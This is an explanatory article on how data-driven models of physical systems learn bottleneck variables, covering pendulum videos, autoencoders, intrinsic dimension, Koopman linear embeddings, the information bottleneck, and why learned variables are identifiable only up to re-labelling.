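# Physical variables and learned bottleneck variables in data-driven models: readability, predictive compactness and translation between them

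## What are physical variables and learned bottleneck variables?

A data-driven model predicts how a physical system behaves from recordings of that system, with little or no help from the laws of physics. Some models use physical variables, which are quantities with an established meaning and an agreed way of measuring them, such as an angle, a concentration or the drag coefficient of a wing. Others use learned variables, also called latent variables, which are numbers that a trained program computes from the raw data without anyone deciding beforehand what they stand for. *Physically Organized Latent Spaces in Unsupervised Autoencoders* (Tognaccini, Saetta and Iaccarino, 2026), a study of air flow around wing sections, uses the terms "physical latent space" and "data-driven latent space". A handful of learned variables can be enough for an accurate model, but the engineer who runs it may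 not know what any of them represents.

### A pendulum on video

A swinging pendulum makes a good example, because everyone knows the right answer and several groups have worked with the same videos of one. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, compiled them, along with videos of eight other systems that range from a double pendulum to a lava lamp and a fire. Each frame has 128 × 128 pixels in three colours, which makes 49,152 numbers. The pendulum itself needs two: the angle θ of the arm and its angular velocity ω, the rate at which the angle changes. The reason is the pendulum's law of motion,

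dθ/dt = ω,  dω/dt = −(g/ℓ) sin θ,

where g is the acceleration of gravity and ℓ an effective length. Put in θ and ω now, and the equations yield their values a moment later, then a moment after that, and so on. Friction would add a term in ω but no new variable. The constants g and ℓ are parameters: they stay the same throughout the swing, so they are not part of its state.

An observable is anything an instrument records, in this case the brightness of each pixel. State variables are a set of quantities whose present values are enough to determine the system's future, or the probabilities of its possible futures if chance plays a part. The pixels of one frame are observables but not state variables, and Chen and colleagues describe them as "neither compact nor complete". They aren't compact because most show background and neighbouring pixels largely repeat each other. They are also incomplete,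 since a picture of the arm hanging straight down looks the same whether the arm is at rest, swinging left or swinging right.

With a second frame, taken a sixtieth of a second later, the angular velocity ω can be estimated by dividing the change in the angle θ by the time between frames. Martini, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2026), in *Information bottleneck for learning the phase space of dynamics*, tested this by training a network to compress one or several frames into two numbers, then trying to recover θ and ω from those numbers. One frame was enough for the angle. The error in the angular velocity was large with one frame and dropped sharply with two, and using more frames brought no measurable gain in predictive information.

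### Other variables for the same motion

A physicist can replace ω with angular momentum, which is ω times the arm's moment of inertia I, and describe the same states equally well. This is a change of coordinates, a smooth relabelling of the states that can also be smoothly undone. Learned variables are often related to physical ones in this way. Kemeth, Bertalan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning emergent PDEs in a learned emergent space*, simulated an oscillating field along a line and recorded it at 128 points. They discarded the points' positions and gave the shuffled recordings to a manifold-learning method, which arranges data so that similar items lie close together. The learned coordinate matched the discarded position one-to-one, but it ran in the opposite direction and was slightly squeezed near the ends.

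Not every plausible pair of quantities works. Chen and colleagues mention kinetic and potential energy as another possible set of state variables for the pendulum, and that falls slightly short. Write the energies as

K = ½Iω²,  U = mgh(1 − cos θ),

with m the mass and h the distance from the pivot to the centre of mass. The standard test for whether such a map has an inverse uses its Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives. Here its rows are (∂K/∂θ, ∂K/∂ω) = (0, Iω) and (∂U/∂θ, ∂U/∂ω) = (mgh sin θ, 0), and its determinant is −Imgh·ω sin θ. Wherever the determinant differs from zero, the map has an inverse nearby: neighbouring states get different pairs of energies. It vanishes at the turning points, where ω = 0, and wherever the arm points straight down or straight up.

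The energies pass the Jacobian test everywhere else, but they still do not uniquely determine the state. The angles θ and −θ have the same potential energy, and ω and −ω have the same kinetic energy, so four different states can share one pair of values. For example, an arm rising on the right and an arm falling through the same position can have the same energies but move differently afterwards, so the energies do not even determine whether K is about to grow or shrink. Adding the signs of θ and ω removes the ambiguity. The Jacobian test cannot detect this ambiguity because it only checks whether a state can be distinguished from nearby states.

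Good re-labellings all keep the same number of variables. The intrinsic dimension of a data set is the smallest number of coordinates needed locally to label the states that occur in it, and for the pendulum it is two. The definition includes "locally" because some variables, like the angle, return to their starting value after a full turn. The pendulum's states therefore form the surface of a cylinder, with θ running around it and ω along it. *Latent Matters* (2026) describes the same shape in trained models of pendulum images, which represent the angle by a circle and so have a barrel-shaped state space. The barrel's surface has two dimensions, although it sits in three-dimensional space.

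Intrinsic dimension can be estimated without knowing any physics, from how the number of data points within a small distance r of a given point grows with r. The number grows in proportion to r on a curve, to r² on a surface, and to r^D in D dimensions. In *LyTimeT*, Yu, Su and colleagues (2025) obtained 2.07 for the single pendulum and 4.02 for the double pendulum, which has two angles and two angular velocities, using an estimator based on the distances to each point's two nearest neighbours. Chen and colleagues round their estimates to the nearest even integer, reasoning that positions and velocities come in pairs. This is sensible, but it relies on knowledge of mechanics, which the method was meant to do without.

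### How an autoencoder produces its variables

Principal component analysis is the classical tool for reducing data like these. It finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. It keeps the first few directions and describes each frame by its position along them. The method is linear, meaning that it rebuilds each frame by adding varying amounts of a few fixed patterns to the average frame. It therefore handles moving objects poorly. Averaging a picture of the pendulum on the left with one of the pendulum on the right gives two faint pendulums rather than one in the middle.

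Champion, Lusch and colleagues (2019), in *Data-driven discovery of coordinates and governing equations*, ran into this with a simulated pendulum video in which a blurred dot marks the centre of mass. Principal component analysis gave them no low-dimensional description, while an autoencoder managed with a single variable. (One and not two, because each image carries only the position. They got the velocity by differentiating.)

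An autoencoder is a neural network in two halves. The encoder e takes the input x, say two video frames written out as a long list of numbers, and returns a short list z = e(x). The decoder d takes z and returns a list as long as x. Training adjusts both halves to make the loss

‖x − d(e(x))‖²

as small as possible on average over the training data. This is the sum of the squared differences between the input and its reconstruction, and nobody has to label anything. The decoder receives z and nothing else, so everything it needs for redrawing the frames must pass through those few numbers. That narrow layer is the bottleneck, and the values in it are the learned variables. The researcher chooses how many there are.

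The reconstruction loss does not measure whether the bottleneck variables z have physical meaning or help predict the future. Any change of coordinates of z works equally well if the decoder undoes it, and Tognaccini and colleagues got different coordinates each time they restarted training from random weights. Martini and colleagues stress that the information needed to reconstruct the data need not be the information that matters for the dynamics. For example, a flickering lamp behind the pendulum would take up room in the bottleneck even though it doesn't affect the swing.

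Chen and colleagues therefore changed the task so that the encoder receives two consecutive frames and the decoder predicts the next frames. Training failed when they made the bottleneck as narrow as the intrinsic dimension from the start. So they first trained a network with a wider bottleneck, estimated the intrinsic dimension of the values in it, and trained a second autoencoder to compress those values into that many numbers.

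### What makes a variable interpretable

The numbers this procedure produces have no units, and an expert must still supply their meaning, as Kramer points out in *Learning state variables for physical systems*, a 2022 commentary on the pendulum work. The 2025 review *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* gives autoencoders two out of five for interpretability because their variables can be hard to read unless training imposes further constraints.

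Here, a variable is interpretable if it has a known meaning, can be measured independently of the network, and appears in known laws. A pendulum's angle is interpretable because it can be measured with a protractor and appears in the pendulum equation. A bottleneck variable becomes interpretable only once someone works out how it relates to interpretable quantities, which is sometimes easy. *Modern applications of machine learning in quantum sciences* (2022) describes an autoencoder trained on the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down. Its learned variable corresponds one-to-one to the magnetization, the average direction of the magnets.

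The usual first step is a probe, a small model trained to read a known quantity from the network's internal values. Yu and colleagues use the simplest form, a weighted sum of the learned variables with weights chosen to minimise the squared error. Chen and colleagues used a small five-layer network instead. It recovered the pendulum's angle from the two learned variables with an error of about 6 degrees, and the angular velocity with an error of about 43 degrees per second. The velocity error is just over a quarter of this pendulum's speed at the bottom of a 30-degree swing, which is roughly 160 degrees per second. Two principal components taken from a much wider bottleneck gave much larger errors of 20 degrees and 135 degrees per second.

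A flexible enough probe could do much of the computation itself, so Martini and colleagues froze their encoder and kept their probes simple. A probe also maps only from z to the physical variables, so its success shows that the angle can be recovered from z, but not whether z holds anything besides the angle and the velocity.

### Readable variables and readable equations

Physicists want laws as well as variables. Symbolic regression tries to automate the discovery of laws by searching for a short formula that fits the data. Kramer traces it to work in the 1970s that led to BACON, a program that tried simple relationships such as constant, linear and inverse ones. Later programs evolve formulas by a kind of artificial selection. Champion and colleagues use a related method, sparse regression, which picks as few terms as possible from a prepared library.

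All of these depend on getting the right variables first. Suppose a network had learned u = e^θ in place of the angle. The pendulum equation would then read

d²u/dt² = (du/dt)²/u − (g/ℓ) u sin(ln u),

which describes the same swing, equally accurately, in a form that few people would recognise. Champion and colleagues get around this by training the encoder and the equation together, so that coordinates with a short equation win out. On the simulated pendulum, five of ten training runs arrived at the correct equation.

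*AutoSINDy* (2026) points out that when a formula has only four to six operations, an analyst can calculate the equilibria by hand, test their stability and derive conservation laws. But a short equation can be written in variables that nobody understands. Rowan and Doostan (2025), in *On the definition and importance of interpretability in scientific machine learning*, cite work that fits short equations to an autoencoder's variables and calls the result interpretable without indicating what the variables mean. If such an equation described a pendulum, an analyst could prove that a stable equilibrium exists without being able to tell that it is the pendulum hanging straight down.

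A formula can also be hard to read even when its variables are physical. Rowan and Doostan give a formula for strain energy, the energy stored in a deformed material, that has exponentials inside a logarithm and is too complicated to understand at a glance. Yet its inputs are standard measures of deformation and its output is an energy, so a specialist knows what it describes. Rowan and Doostan require more than readable variables. They call a model interpretable only if it follows from basic physical principles or is an empirical part of a model that does. Kepler's laws of planetary motion did not meet that standard at first. They were short and described orbits and periods that astronomers could measure, but nobody could explain why they held until Newton derived them about 70 years later.

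### Few variables or familiar ones

The pendulum is an easy case because its familiar variables are also as few as possible. In other systems, the available physical variables may be too many and overlap heavily, or they may omit something that prediction requires, as the angle does without the velocity. *Coarse-graining the Dynamics of a Driven Interface* (2009) began with a single physical variable for a moving boundary in a material, the number of impurities on it. A manifold-learning method returned two coordinates, so a physical description required a second quantity, one that also reflected the boundary's shape.

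Learned variables are less legible than physical ones, but they avoid both problems when training goes well, because the researcher can narrow the bottleneck until predictions start to get worse. The researcher still has to balance keeping the information that prediction needs against keeping little information. *Constrained latent state modeling* (2026) lists this as the first tension in the field, and the information bottleneck, a method from information theory, expresses it as a formula.

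*Learning Effective SDEs from Brownian Dynamics Simulations of Colloidal Particles* (2022) finds that two learned coordinates are enough to describe the arrangement of simulated colloids, tiny particles suspended in a fluid. Physicists already had three quantities for measuring how far such particles have condensed into an ordered cluster. The learned coordinates are clearly related to these quantities, since condensed arrangements lie at the centre of a plot of the learned coordinates and fluid-like ones lie further out. But no two of the three quantities match the two learned coordinates one-to-one.

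## How few variables does prediction need?

Predictive parsimony means keeping as little as possible about the present while still predicting the future as well as the full data would. "Little" can mean few variables, few bits of information in those variables, or few terms in their equations. A model can do well by one of these measures and badly by another.

Counting variables only makes sense if they vary smoothly with the state. Otherwise, someone could merge the pendulum's angle and angular velocity into a single number by alternating their digits, so that 12.34 and 56.78 became 1526.3748. The merged number would contain all the information in the original pair, but nearly equal angles, such as 19.99 and 20.00, would give very different numbers, and nobody could write a usable equation for how the merged number changes.

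### One system written three ways

Brunton, Brunton and colleagues (2015), in *Koopman invariant subspaces and finite linear representations of nonlinear dynamical systems*, study a system that shows the conflict well:

dx₁/dt = a x₁,  dx₂/dt = b(x₂ − x₁²).

With a = −0.05 and b = −1, x₁ dies away slowly while x₂ moves quickly towards the square of x₁. There are two variables and three terms, and the squared term makes the system nonlinear. Now add a third variable, x₃ = x₁². By the chain rule its rate of change is 2x₁ · a x₁ = 2a x₃, so the system becomes

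dx₁/dt = a x₁,  dx₂/dt = b x₂ − b x₃,  dx₃/dt = 2a x₃.

Every rate is now a weighted sum of the variables, so the system is linear. An engineer can solve it exactly, tell from the coefficients whether it is stable, and use standard methods to control it. In a variant with a control input, Brunton and colleagues designed a controller from the three-variable version, and its cost function came to about a third of the value for a controller based on the usual linear approximation. The linear version needs a third variable and a fourth term, but no more bits, because x₁ determines x₃.

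There is a third way to write the system. Keep x₁ and replace x₂ with

φ = x₂ − c x₁²,  where c = b/(b − 2a).

Then dφ/dt = bφ, which leaves two variables, two terms and no squares. This looks like the best of the three, but x₂ is no longer one of the variables. Recovering it takes the formula x₂ = φ + c x₁², so the square has moved out of the equations and into the readout. If x₂ were a concentration that a chemist wanted to follow directly in a linear model, the chemist would have to accept the third variable. (The formula for c also breaks down when b = 2a.)

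The number of variables needed also depends on when the prediction starts and how accurate it must be. Over ten units of time, φ shrinks by a factor of about 22,000, while x₁ shrinks by 39%. After that, x₂ is very nearly 1.11 x₁², so x₁ alone predicts both.

### Linear models of nonlinear systems

Adding x₁² is an instance of an idea Bernard Koopman published in 1931, which is to follow functions of the state, such as x₁, x₁² or the brightness of a pixel, instead of the state itself. The rule that turns each function's present value into its later value is linear, however complicated the motion is, because the later value of a sum is the sum of the later values. But the list of functions usually never ends. In the example, the rate of change of x₁² involved only x₁². If the first equation had been dx₁/dt = a x₁ + x₁², the rate of x₁² would have contained x₁³, the rate of x₁³ would have contained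 x₁⁴, and so on.

Brunton and colleagues show that this problem is common. A linear system can have only one isolated resting point, so no finite linear model that includes the original state variables can exactly reproduce a system with several such points. The pendulum has two, hanging down and balanced upright. It also swings more slowly when it swings wider, whereas a linear model oscillates at fixed frequencies. In *Deep learning for universal linear embeddings of nonlinear dynamics*, Lusch (2017) kept the number of variables small by training an additional network to supply the frequency, which can then vary from swing to swing.

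Moore, Mann and Chen (2024), in *Automated Global Analysis of Experimental Dynamics through Low-Dimensional Linear Embeddings*, kept the coefficients fixed and looked for the smallest linear model that still predicted well. (Chen was also the first author of the pendulum-video study.) Their encoder turns a short history of measurements into a few learned variables, a linear law moves these forward in time, and a decoder turns them back into measurements. Because the decoder is nonlinear, the original variables need not appear in the linear model. The training loss has five parts:

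- the error in reconstructing the present state;
- the mismatch between the learned variables' rates of change and the linear law;
- the error in predicting the learned variables;
- the error in predicting the measurements after decoding;
- a penalty for any component that would grow without limit.

The fourth part keeps the encoder from shrinking all its outputs towards zero, which would make the learned variables easy to predict but useless. In tests on a simulated system of magnets, adding this part and the input history cut the error in the predicted measurements to about a tenth of an earlier method's.

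Moore and colleagues then trained models of different sizes and chose the smallest whose error was not noticeably worse than that of larger ones.

| System | Usual state variables | Variables in the linear model |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 3 |
| Van der Pol oscillator (an electrical circuit) | 2 | 3 |
| Duffing oscillator (a particle with two resting places) | 2 | 6 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model (a nerve cell) | 4 | 3 |
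| Lorenz-96 model (a simplified atmosphere), periodic case | 40 | 14 |

The pendulum model could not reproduce the change in frequency with two variables, and with four it had an extra oscillation that was probably spurious. The Duffing model includes a variable that barely changes over time, and its value indicates which of the two resting points the particle will end up at. This gets around the problem of multiple resting points, since a linear model with a constant variable can come to rest at different values of that variable.

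The study appeared in *npj Complexity* in December 2025. Duke Pratt School of Engineering's announcement, *AI Learns to Build Simple Equations for Complex Systems* (2025), describes many of the models as more than ten times smaller than those from earlier machine learning. The comparison is with other linear models, which had used 21 to 1,000 variables for the Duffing oscillator. The first three models in the table use more variables than the usual state descriptions, while the nerve-cell model uses fewer. Moore and colleagues take the nerve-cell model's smaller size as a sign of redundancy in Hodgkin and Huxley's four variables. They may be right, but the data only show that three are enough for the kinds of trajectory in the data set, and a cell under different stimulation could still need the fourth.

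### How many measurements are enough

An instrument often records only one of the quantities needed for prediction. Past readings can then replace the missing variables, as a second video frame supplies the pendulum's velocity. Two theorems give a number of readings that is enough under suitable conditions.

Hassler Whitney proved in the 1930s that any smooth n-dimensional shape fits into a space of 2n + 1 dimensions without crossing itself. Crossings matter for prediction because two different states would share the same coordinates, so a model could not use those coordinates to determine which future follows. Two n-dimensional pieces in a space of N dimensions typically meet in a set of dimension 2n − N, so they typically miss each other once N reaches 2n + 1. For example, if two curves cross in a plane, nudging one slightly only moves the crossing, but in three dimensions a nudge separates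 them.

Floris Takens showed in 1981 that the 2n + 1 coordinates can be readings of a single quantity at evenly spaced times. For almost any choice of quantity and time step, these readings identify the state. The pendulum has n = 2, so five readings are enough.

Two readings may not be enough. Suppose the instrument records only how far the pendulum's bob is to the left or right of the pivot. Two readings give this distance and its rate of change, but both are the same for an arm at angle θ with angular velocity ω and for its mirror image above or below the pivot, at angle π − θ with angular velocity −ω. A third reading usually separates the two, because they accelerate differently. However, no number of readings can distinguish an arm hanging at rest from one balanced upright, since the distance is always zero for both. This is why the theorem holds for "almost any" quantity rather than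 every quantity. Measuring along a slightly tilted direction would distinguish the two arms.

2n + 1 coordinates are guaranteed to be enough, but many systems need fewer. The pendulum's states form a cylinder, which can be flattened into a flat ring, so two coordinates are enough. A system whose states form a sphere needs three, even though a sphere is also two-dimensional.

The theorem also doesn't specify how long a history is useful in practice. Moore and colleagues gave their pendulum encoder past values even though it already had the angle and the velocity, because functions of a whole stretch of motion make it easier to find a linear law. Predictions stopped improving once the history covered a full cycle of the statistical dependence between present and past values. For a real double pendulum, this required about 1.25 seconds of history.

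### Counting bits

Information theory offers a way to measure how much a set of variables contains, however many there are. The entropy of a quantity X is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

which is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to find out its value. The mutual information I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) is the average number of bits by which knowing Y reduces the uncertainty about X. It is the same in both directions.

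Consider a dial with eight positions that moves forward one position every second, next to a lamp that comes on or stays off at random each second. Finding the dial's first position takes 3 bits, and after that its movement holds no surprises. The lamp adds 1 bit every second. A recording of T seconds therefore has an entropy of S(T) = 3 + T bits. Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby, in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, define predictive information as the mutual information between past and future:

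I_pred = S(T) + S(T′) − S(T + T′),

where T is the length of the past and T′ the length of the future. For the dial and lamp this comes to 3 bits, however long the recording is. After 1,000 seconds an observer has collected 1,003 bits, of which 3 help to predict anything.

Bialek and colleagues prove that this happens generally. The part of the entropy that grows in proportion to time cancels out of the formula for predictive information, so the predictive share of all the information collected tends to zero. The predictive information may stay finite, as it does here, or keep growing slowly. If the observer must also learn K unknown constants in the underlying rule from N observations, the predictive information typically grows as (K/2) log₂ N.

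A sufficient statistic is a summary of the past that keeps all its predictive information. If X is the past, Y the future and Z the summary, this means I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y). No summary can do better, because processing data cannot add information about the future. The dial's current position is sufficient. The position and the lamp's last state together are also sufficient, but they include a bit that doesn't improve the prediction.

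Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, show how to remove such extras. They group two pasts into the same "causal state" if both give the same probabilities for every possible future. The dial has eight causal states, one for each position, and the lamp's history makes no difference. Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that causal states predict as well as the entire past and that no equally good predictor needs less memory. Any other set of states that predicts as well must subdivide the causal states, as the sixteen combinations of dial position and lamp do. The proof covers processes with discrete values and time steps whose statistics do not change over time. It determines the groups but not their labels, and this freedom in labelling is much greater when the variables are continuous.

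Exact sufficiency is a demanding standard. With noisy, continuous measurements, almost every past gives slightly different odds for the future, so grouping only the pasts that match exactly saves very little. The review *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) presents the information bottleneck as the answer to this problem. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek introduced it in *The information bottleneck method*. It chooses the summary Z that minimises

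L = I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y).

The first term is the number of bits that Z keeps about the past, and the second is the number it provides about the future. The constant β sets how many bits of memory one bit of prediction is worth. For the dial, keeping the position gives L = 3 − 3β. Adding the lamp's last state gives 4 − 3β, which is always worse, and keeping nothing gives 0, so keeping only the position is best when β is greater than 1. In a real system, some details help prediction only a little, and Z includes them one by one as β increases. As β grows without limit, Z becomes a sufficient statistic.

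### Learning to predict without reconstructing

An autoencoder can use capacity on irrelevant details such as the lamp and also lose information that matters for prediction. A pendulum moving at 160 degrees per second turns less than 3 degrees between frames, so two consecutive frames look almost the same. An autoencoder can reproduce both fairly well while encoding the velocity poorly, but a small error in velocity makes the forecast badly wrong a second later.

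Martini and colleagues therefore dropped reconstruction altogether. Their method, the Dynamical Symmetric Information Bottleneck or DySIB, compresses both the past and the future and makes the two summaries informative about each other:

L = I(X;Z_X) + I(Y;Z_Y) − β I(Z_X;Z_Y).

They applied it to 1,200 of the pendulum videos, each one second long, after shrinking the frames to 28 × 28 greyscale pixels. They trained on up to 1,000 videos and kept 200 for testing. X is a short run of frames, and Y is a run of the same length that starts one frame later.

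The same encoder processes both runs, so past and future share one set of coordinates. A second network, the increment predictor, takes Z_X and estimates the change that leads to Z_Y, along with its uncertainty. It predicts a change because physical states differ only slightly after a sixtieth of a second. To estimate the mutual information, the method takes 1,024 pairs at a time and measures how well the predictor can match each past with its own future among all the others. Shrinking every summary to zero would not raise the estimate, because all the futures would then be identical.

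With β set at 100, the penalty on bits has little effect, and most of the compression comes from the width of the bottleneck. In practice, then, DySIB uses bits to decide how many variables to keep. The estimated information rose when the bottleneck went from one variable to two, then levelled off. This levelling-off is more informative than the number of bits, which grew by about one with each doubling of the training videos and could not exceed 10 with 1,024 pairs. The earlier finding that two frames are enough also held when the past and future runs did not overlap.

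The two learned variables arrange the pendulum's states in a ring, up to a change of coordinates. The angle varies around the ring, and the angular velocity varies outwards from the centre. Small swings form closed loops around the hanging position, while full rotations circle the hole in the middle. When Martini and colleagues applied the increment predictor repeatedly, its error grew roughly in proportion to time. They do not claim that the model gets the period or the energy exactly right.

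DySIB had to train on only 4 to 8 videos before probes could read the angle accurately, but on about 256 before they could read the angular velocity, which shows only in the slight difference between two frames.

These results come from the best of ten training runs. For each setting, Martini and colleagues started from ten different sets of random weights and reported the run with the most mutual information on the test videos. This is a fair way to choose, since it does not use the true angles and would work on an unfamiliar system. But they measured the probe errors on the same 200 test videos, and a separate set would have been a stricter test. The choice matters a great deal when the bottleneck is narrow, as the angle errors of two simple probes show:

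| Bottleneck | Probe | Lowest error in ten runs | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 variables | weighted sum of 512 fixed random features | 1.62° | 15.79° |
| 2 variables | small two-layer network | 0.28° | 13.49° |
| 8 variables | weighted sum of 512 fixed random features | 0.17° | 0.20° |
| 8 variables | small two-layer network | 0.20° | 0.23° |

Some runs with two variables succeeded and others failed badly, while all the runs with eight worked. Two estimators still put the intrinsic dimension of the eight-variable states at about two, because the states lay on a curved two-dimensional surface inside the eight-dimensional space. Martini and colleagues suggest training with a bottleneck that is too wide and estimating the dimension afterwards, much as the original study of the pendulum videos did. This is more reliable, but it leaves eight overlapping variables when two would be enough.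 The first two principal components contain about 90% of the variance but distort the ring, so compressing the eight variables properly takes another nonlinear step.

Prediction is a better filter than reconstruction, but it doesn't remove everything irrelevant. A wall clock behind the pendulum would be perfectly predictable, so DySIB could well encode the position of its second hand. The pendulum videos contain no such distraction and little noise, and the right answer was known in advance. Martini and colleagues name strong noise, chaos and systems with unknown state variables as the real tests. Chaos may be especially hard for any method that chooses the number of variables by finding where performance levels off. When Moore and colleagues modelled the real double pendulum, the prediction error hardly depended on the number of variables, so the error curve didn't clearly show how many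 to use.

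## Why are many sets of learned variables equally good?

If one set of variables works, infinitely many others reconstruct the data and predict the future just as accurately. Finding the right number of variables therefore does not determine which ones a network will learn.

### Swapping one set for another

Take a trained autoencoder with encoder e and decoder d, and let h be any change of coordinates. Build a new encoder that computes w = h(e(x)) and a new decoder that computes d(h⁻¹(w)). The new decoder begins by undoing the new encoder's last step, so

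d(h⁻¹(h(e(x)))) = d(e(x)),

and every reconstruction matches the old one pixel for pixel. The reconstruction loss is therefore the same for w as for the original variables z.

The predictions carry over as well. If the old variables obey dz/dt = f(z), the chain rule gives

dw/dt = Dh(h⁻¹(w)) f(h⁻¹(w)),

where Dh is the Jacobian of h. A forecast that starts at h(z) and follows this equation stays in step with the old forecast, and the two decode to the same images. So if z gives a closed model, one whose variables predict their own future without outside help, w does too.

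Mutual information between past and future cannot be used to choose between these sets of variables either. It is the average logarithm of p(z_X, z_Y) / (p(z_X) p(z_Y)), and a change of coordinates multiplies the top and bottom by the same factors, so the ratio stays the same. For example, the DySIB variables of Martini and colleagues matched the pendulum's states only up to a rotation and a reflection.

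Real networks have a limited size, and training may favour some functions over others, so not every h is equally likely in practice. But reconstruction and prediction accuracy don't explain why one set of variables is more likely than another.

### A simple oscillator with a complicated equation

A weight on a spring, in suitable units, has position x and velocity y with

dx/dt = y,  dy/dt = −x.

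Now describe it by u = x and v = y + x³. This is a change of coordinates, because x = u and y = v − u³ recover the original pair. By the chain rule, dv/dt = dy/dt + 3x² dx/dt = −x + 3x²y, and replacing x and y gives

du/dt = v − u³,  dv/dt = −u + 3u²v − 3u⁵.

The original and new equations agree at x = 1 and y = 2, where u = 1 and v = 3. The original equations give dx/dt = 2 and dy/dt = −1, so du/dt = 2 and dv/dt = −1 + 3·1·2 = 5. The new equations give du/dt = 3 − 1 = 2 and dv/dt = −1 + 9 − 3 = 5.

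There are still two variables and the predictions are the same, but the equations now have five terms instead of two, with powers up to the fifth. They are also misleading, because the term −u³ looks like friction although this oscillator never loses energy.

Here u is still the position, which an experimenter can measure with a ruler. Measuring one variable does not determine the other variable or the equation for the measured one. *Structural functional identifiability and model discovery in differential equation models* (2026) proves a similar result for models with unknown functions in their equations. The functions are identifiable when every state is observed, but a single unobserved state is enough to make them unidentifiable.

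Even when learned variables satisfy the known equation perfectly, they can differ from the physical variables. The state that a frictionless pendulum will reach one second from now obeys exactly the same equation as its present state, and going from one to the other is a change of coordinates because the motion can be run backwards. A network could therefore learn the angle and velocity one second in the future and still match the pendulum equation perfectly. For the spring, looking a quarter of a period ahead turns x into y and y into −x, so the learned "position" would be the velocity.

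### Why independence does not single out the right variables

One approach assumes that the real causes behind the data vary separately, and so looks for statistically independent variables. Independent component analysis does this for mixed signals, such as several voices recorded by several microphones. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) explains that the method recovers the sources, up to their order and scale, when the mixing is linear and the sources do not follow Gaussian (bell-curve) distributions. Gaussian sources of equal variance form a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation, so the method cannot find the original axes.

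With nonlinear mixing, independence is far too weak. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that there are always infinitely many solutions if the mixing function is unrestricted. The core of the argument goes back to a construction that Georges Darmois published in 1952. From any two quantities x₁ and x₂, define

g(a, b) = P(x₂ < b | x₁ = a).

If x₁ is a person's height and x₂ their weight, g is the person's weight percentile among people of the same height. These percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 1 at every height, so height and g are independent components of the data. Weight and the height percentile among people of the same weight are also independent, as is any pair built the same way from a mixture of height and weight.

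The construction treats the data as separate samples with no time order. It also allows any smooth, invertible mixing function.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, extended the argument to "disentangled" variables, meaning that changing one real factor changes only one learned variable. They assume at least two factors, which are independent and which nobody observes. Their proof gives a recipe for scrambling the factors without changing their joint distribution:

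1. Convert each factor to its percentile, and the percentile to the matching value on a standard bell curve.
2. Rotate the resulting round cloud so that every new axis mixes all the old ones.
3. Convert back to the original distributions.

Suppose two independent factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and take the point (0.50, 0.84). Converting each number to the standard bell-curve value at the same percentile gives about (0, 1), a 45-degree rotation turns this into (−0.71, 0.71), and converting back gives (0.24, 0.76). If only the first factor rises to 0.84, the result becomes (0.50, 0.92), so both new variables change. The new variables are still independent and evenly spread, and with a decoder that reverses these steps, they produce exactly the same data.

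Locatello and colleagues point out that real data may have structure that a well-chosen method could exploit. To look for signs of this, they trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven image data sets. The random seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the method, and they found no way to pick out the good models without using the true factors.

Independence between learned variables is often the wrong aim for physical systems. A spring of known energy has zero velocity at its maximum displacement, so its position and velocity are strongly dependent. *Identifying latent state transition in non-linear dynamical systems* (Hızlı, Yıldız and colleagues, 2024) makes the same objection to methods that assume components do not influence each other.

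### What extra information can settle

Identifiability means that the data and the assumptions together fix the variables up to a stated class of re-labellings. Time order alone does not provide it if the model may use any dynamics, because a change of coordinates carries whole trajectories over. A successful theorem needs an assumption that most re-labellings would break. If x and y are the spring's true variables, the leftover freedom is usually one of these:

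- an affine map, such as (x + y, y − x);
- a new order and a separate re-labelling of each variable, such as (y + y³, x);
- a new order, scale and zero point, such as (2y + 1, −x).

*A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) also describes a weaker result, in which a method can separate groups of variables but not the variables within a group. For example, it might separate a pendulum's state from a lamp's brightness but mix the pendulum's angle with its velocity.

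*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) adds an observed label, such as the recording segment or the experimental condition. Its method, iVAE, is a variational autoencoder, which encodes each input as a probability distribution instead of a single point. iVAE assumes that the variables are independent once the label is known, and that their distributions change with the label.

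Hyvärinen and colleagues sketch why this helps. In a simple case, the log-density of variable sᵢ in segment τ is bᵢ(sᵢ) + λ_{τ,i} qᵢ(sᵢ), apart from a constant. The log-density of the data is the sum of these terms plus a term for how much the mixing function stretches space. That stretching is the same in every segment, so subtracting segment 0 from segment τ removes it and leaves

Σᵢ (λ_{τ,i} − λ_{0,i}) qᵢ(sᵢ).

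Two models that fit every segment must agree on all these sums. With enough segments, one can solve for the qᵢ, so one model's qᵢ are a linear function of the other's. Under further conditions, this function only reorders the qᵢ. If only the variances change between segments, then qᵢ(sᵢ) = sᵢ², and the theorem recovers each variable except for its sign.

For two variables whose means and variances both change, the theorem needs five suitably different labels to identify the variables up to their order and a separate one-to-one transformation of each. If the variables are Gaussian and only their means change, rotated versions of them can fit equally well. In a simulation with five sources and 40 segments, iVAE's variables had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true ones, while three methods without labels failed. The theorem's guarantee assumes ideal conditions, which *I Don't Need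 u* (2021) lists as unlimited flexibility, infinite data and training that finds the best possible solution.

Random noise can also reveal the coordinates. Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models*, prove that the variables are identifiable up to an affine map if some smoothness conditions hold and each step adds Gaussian noise with the same covariance everywhere. For the spring, suppose small, independent random kicks of variance σ² hit x and y. A kick of size δ to x moves v = y + x³ by about 3x²δ, so the noise in v has variance σ²(1 + 9x⁴). This variance is ten times as large at x = 1 as at x = 0, which violates the assumption of constant covariance.

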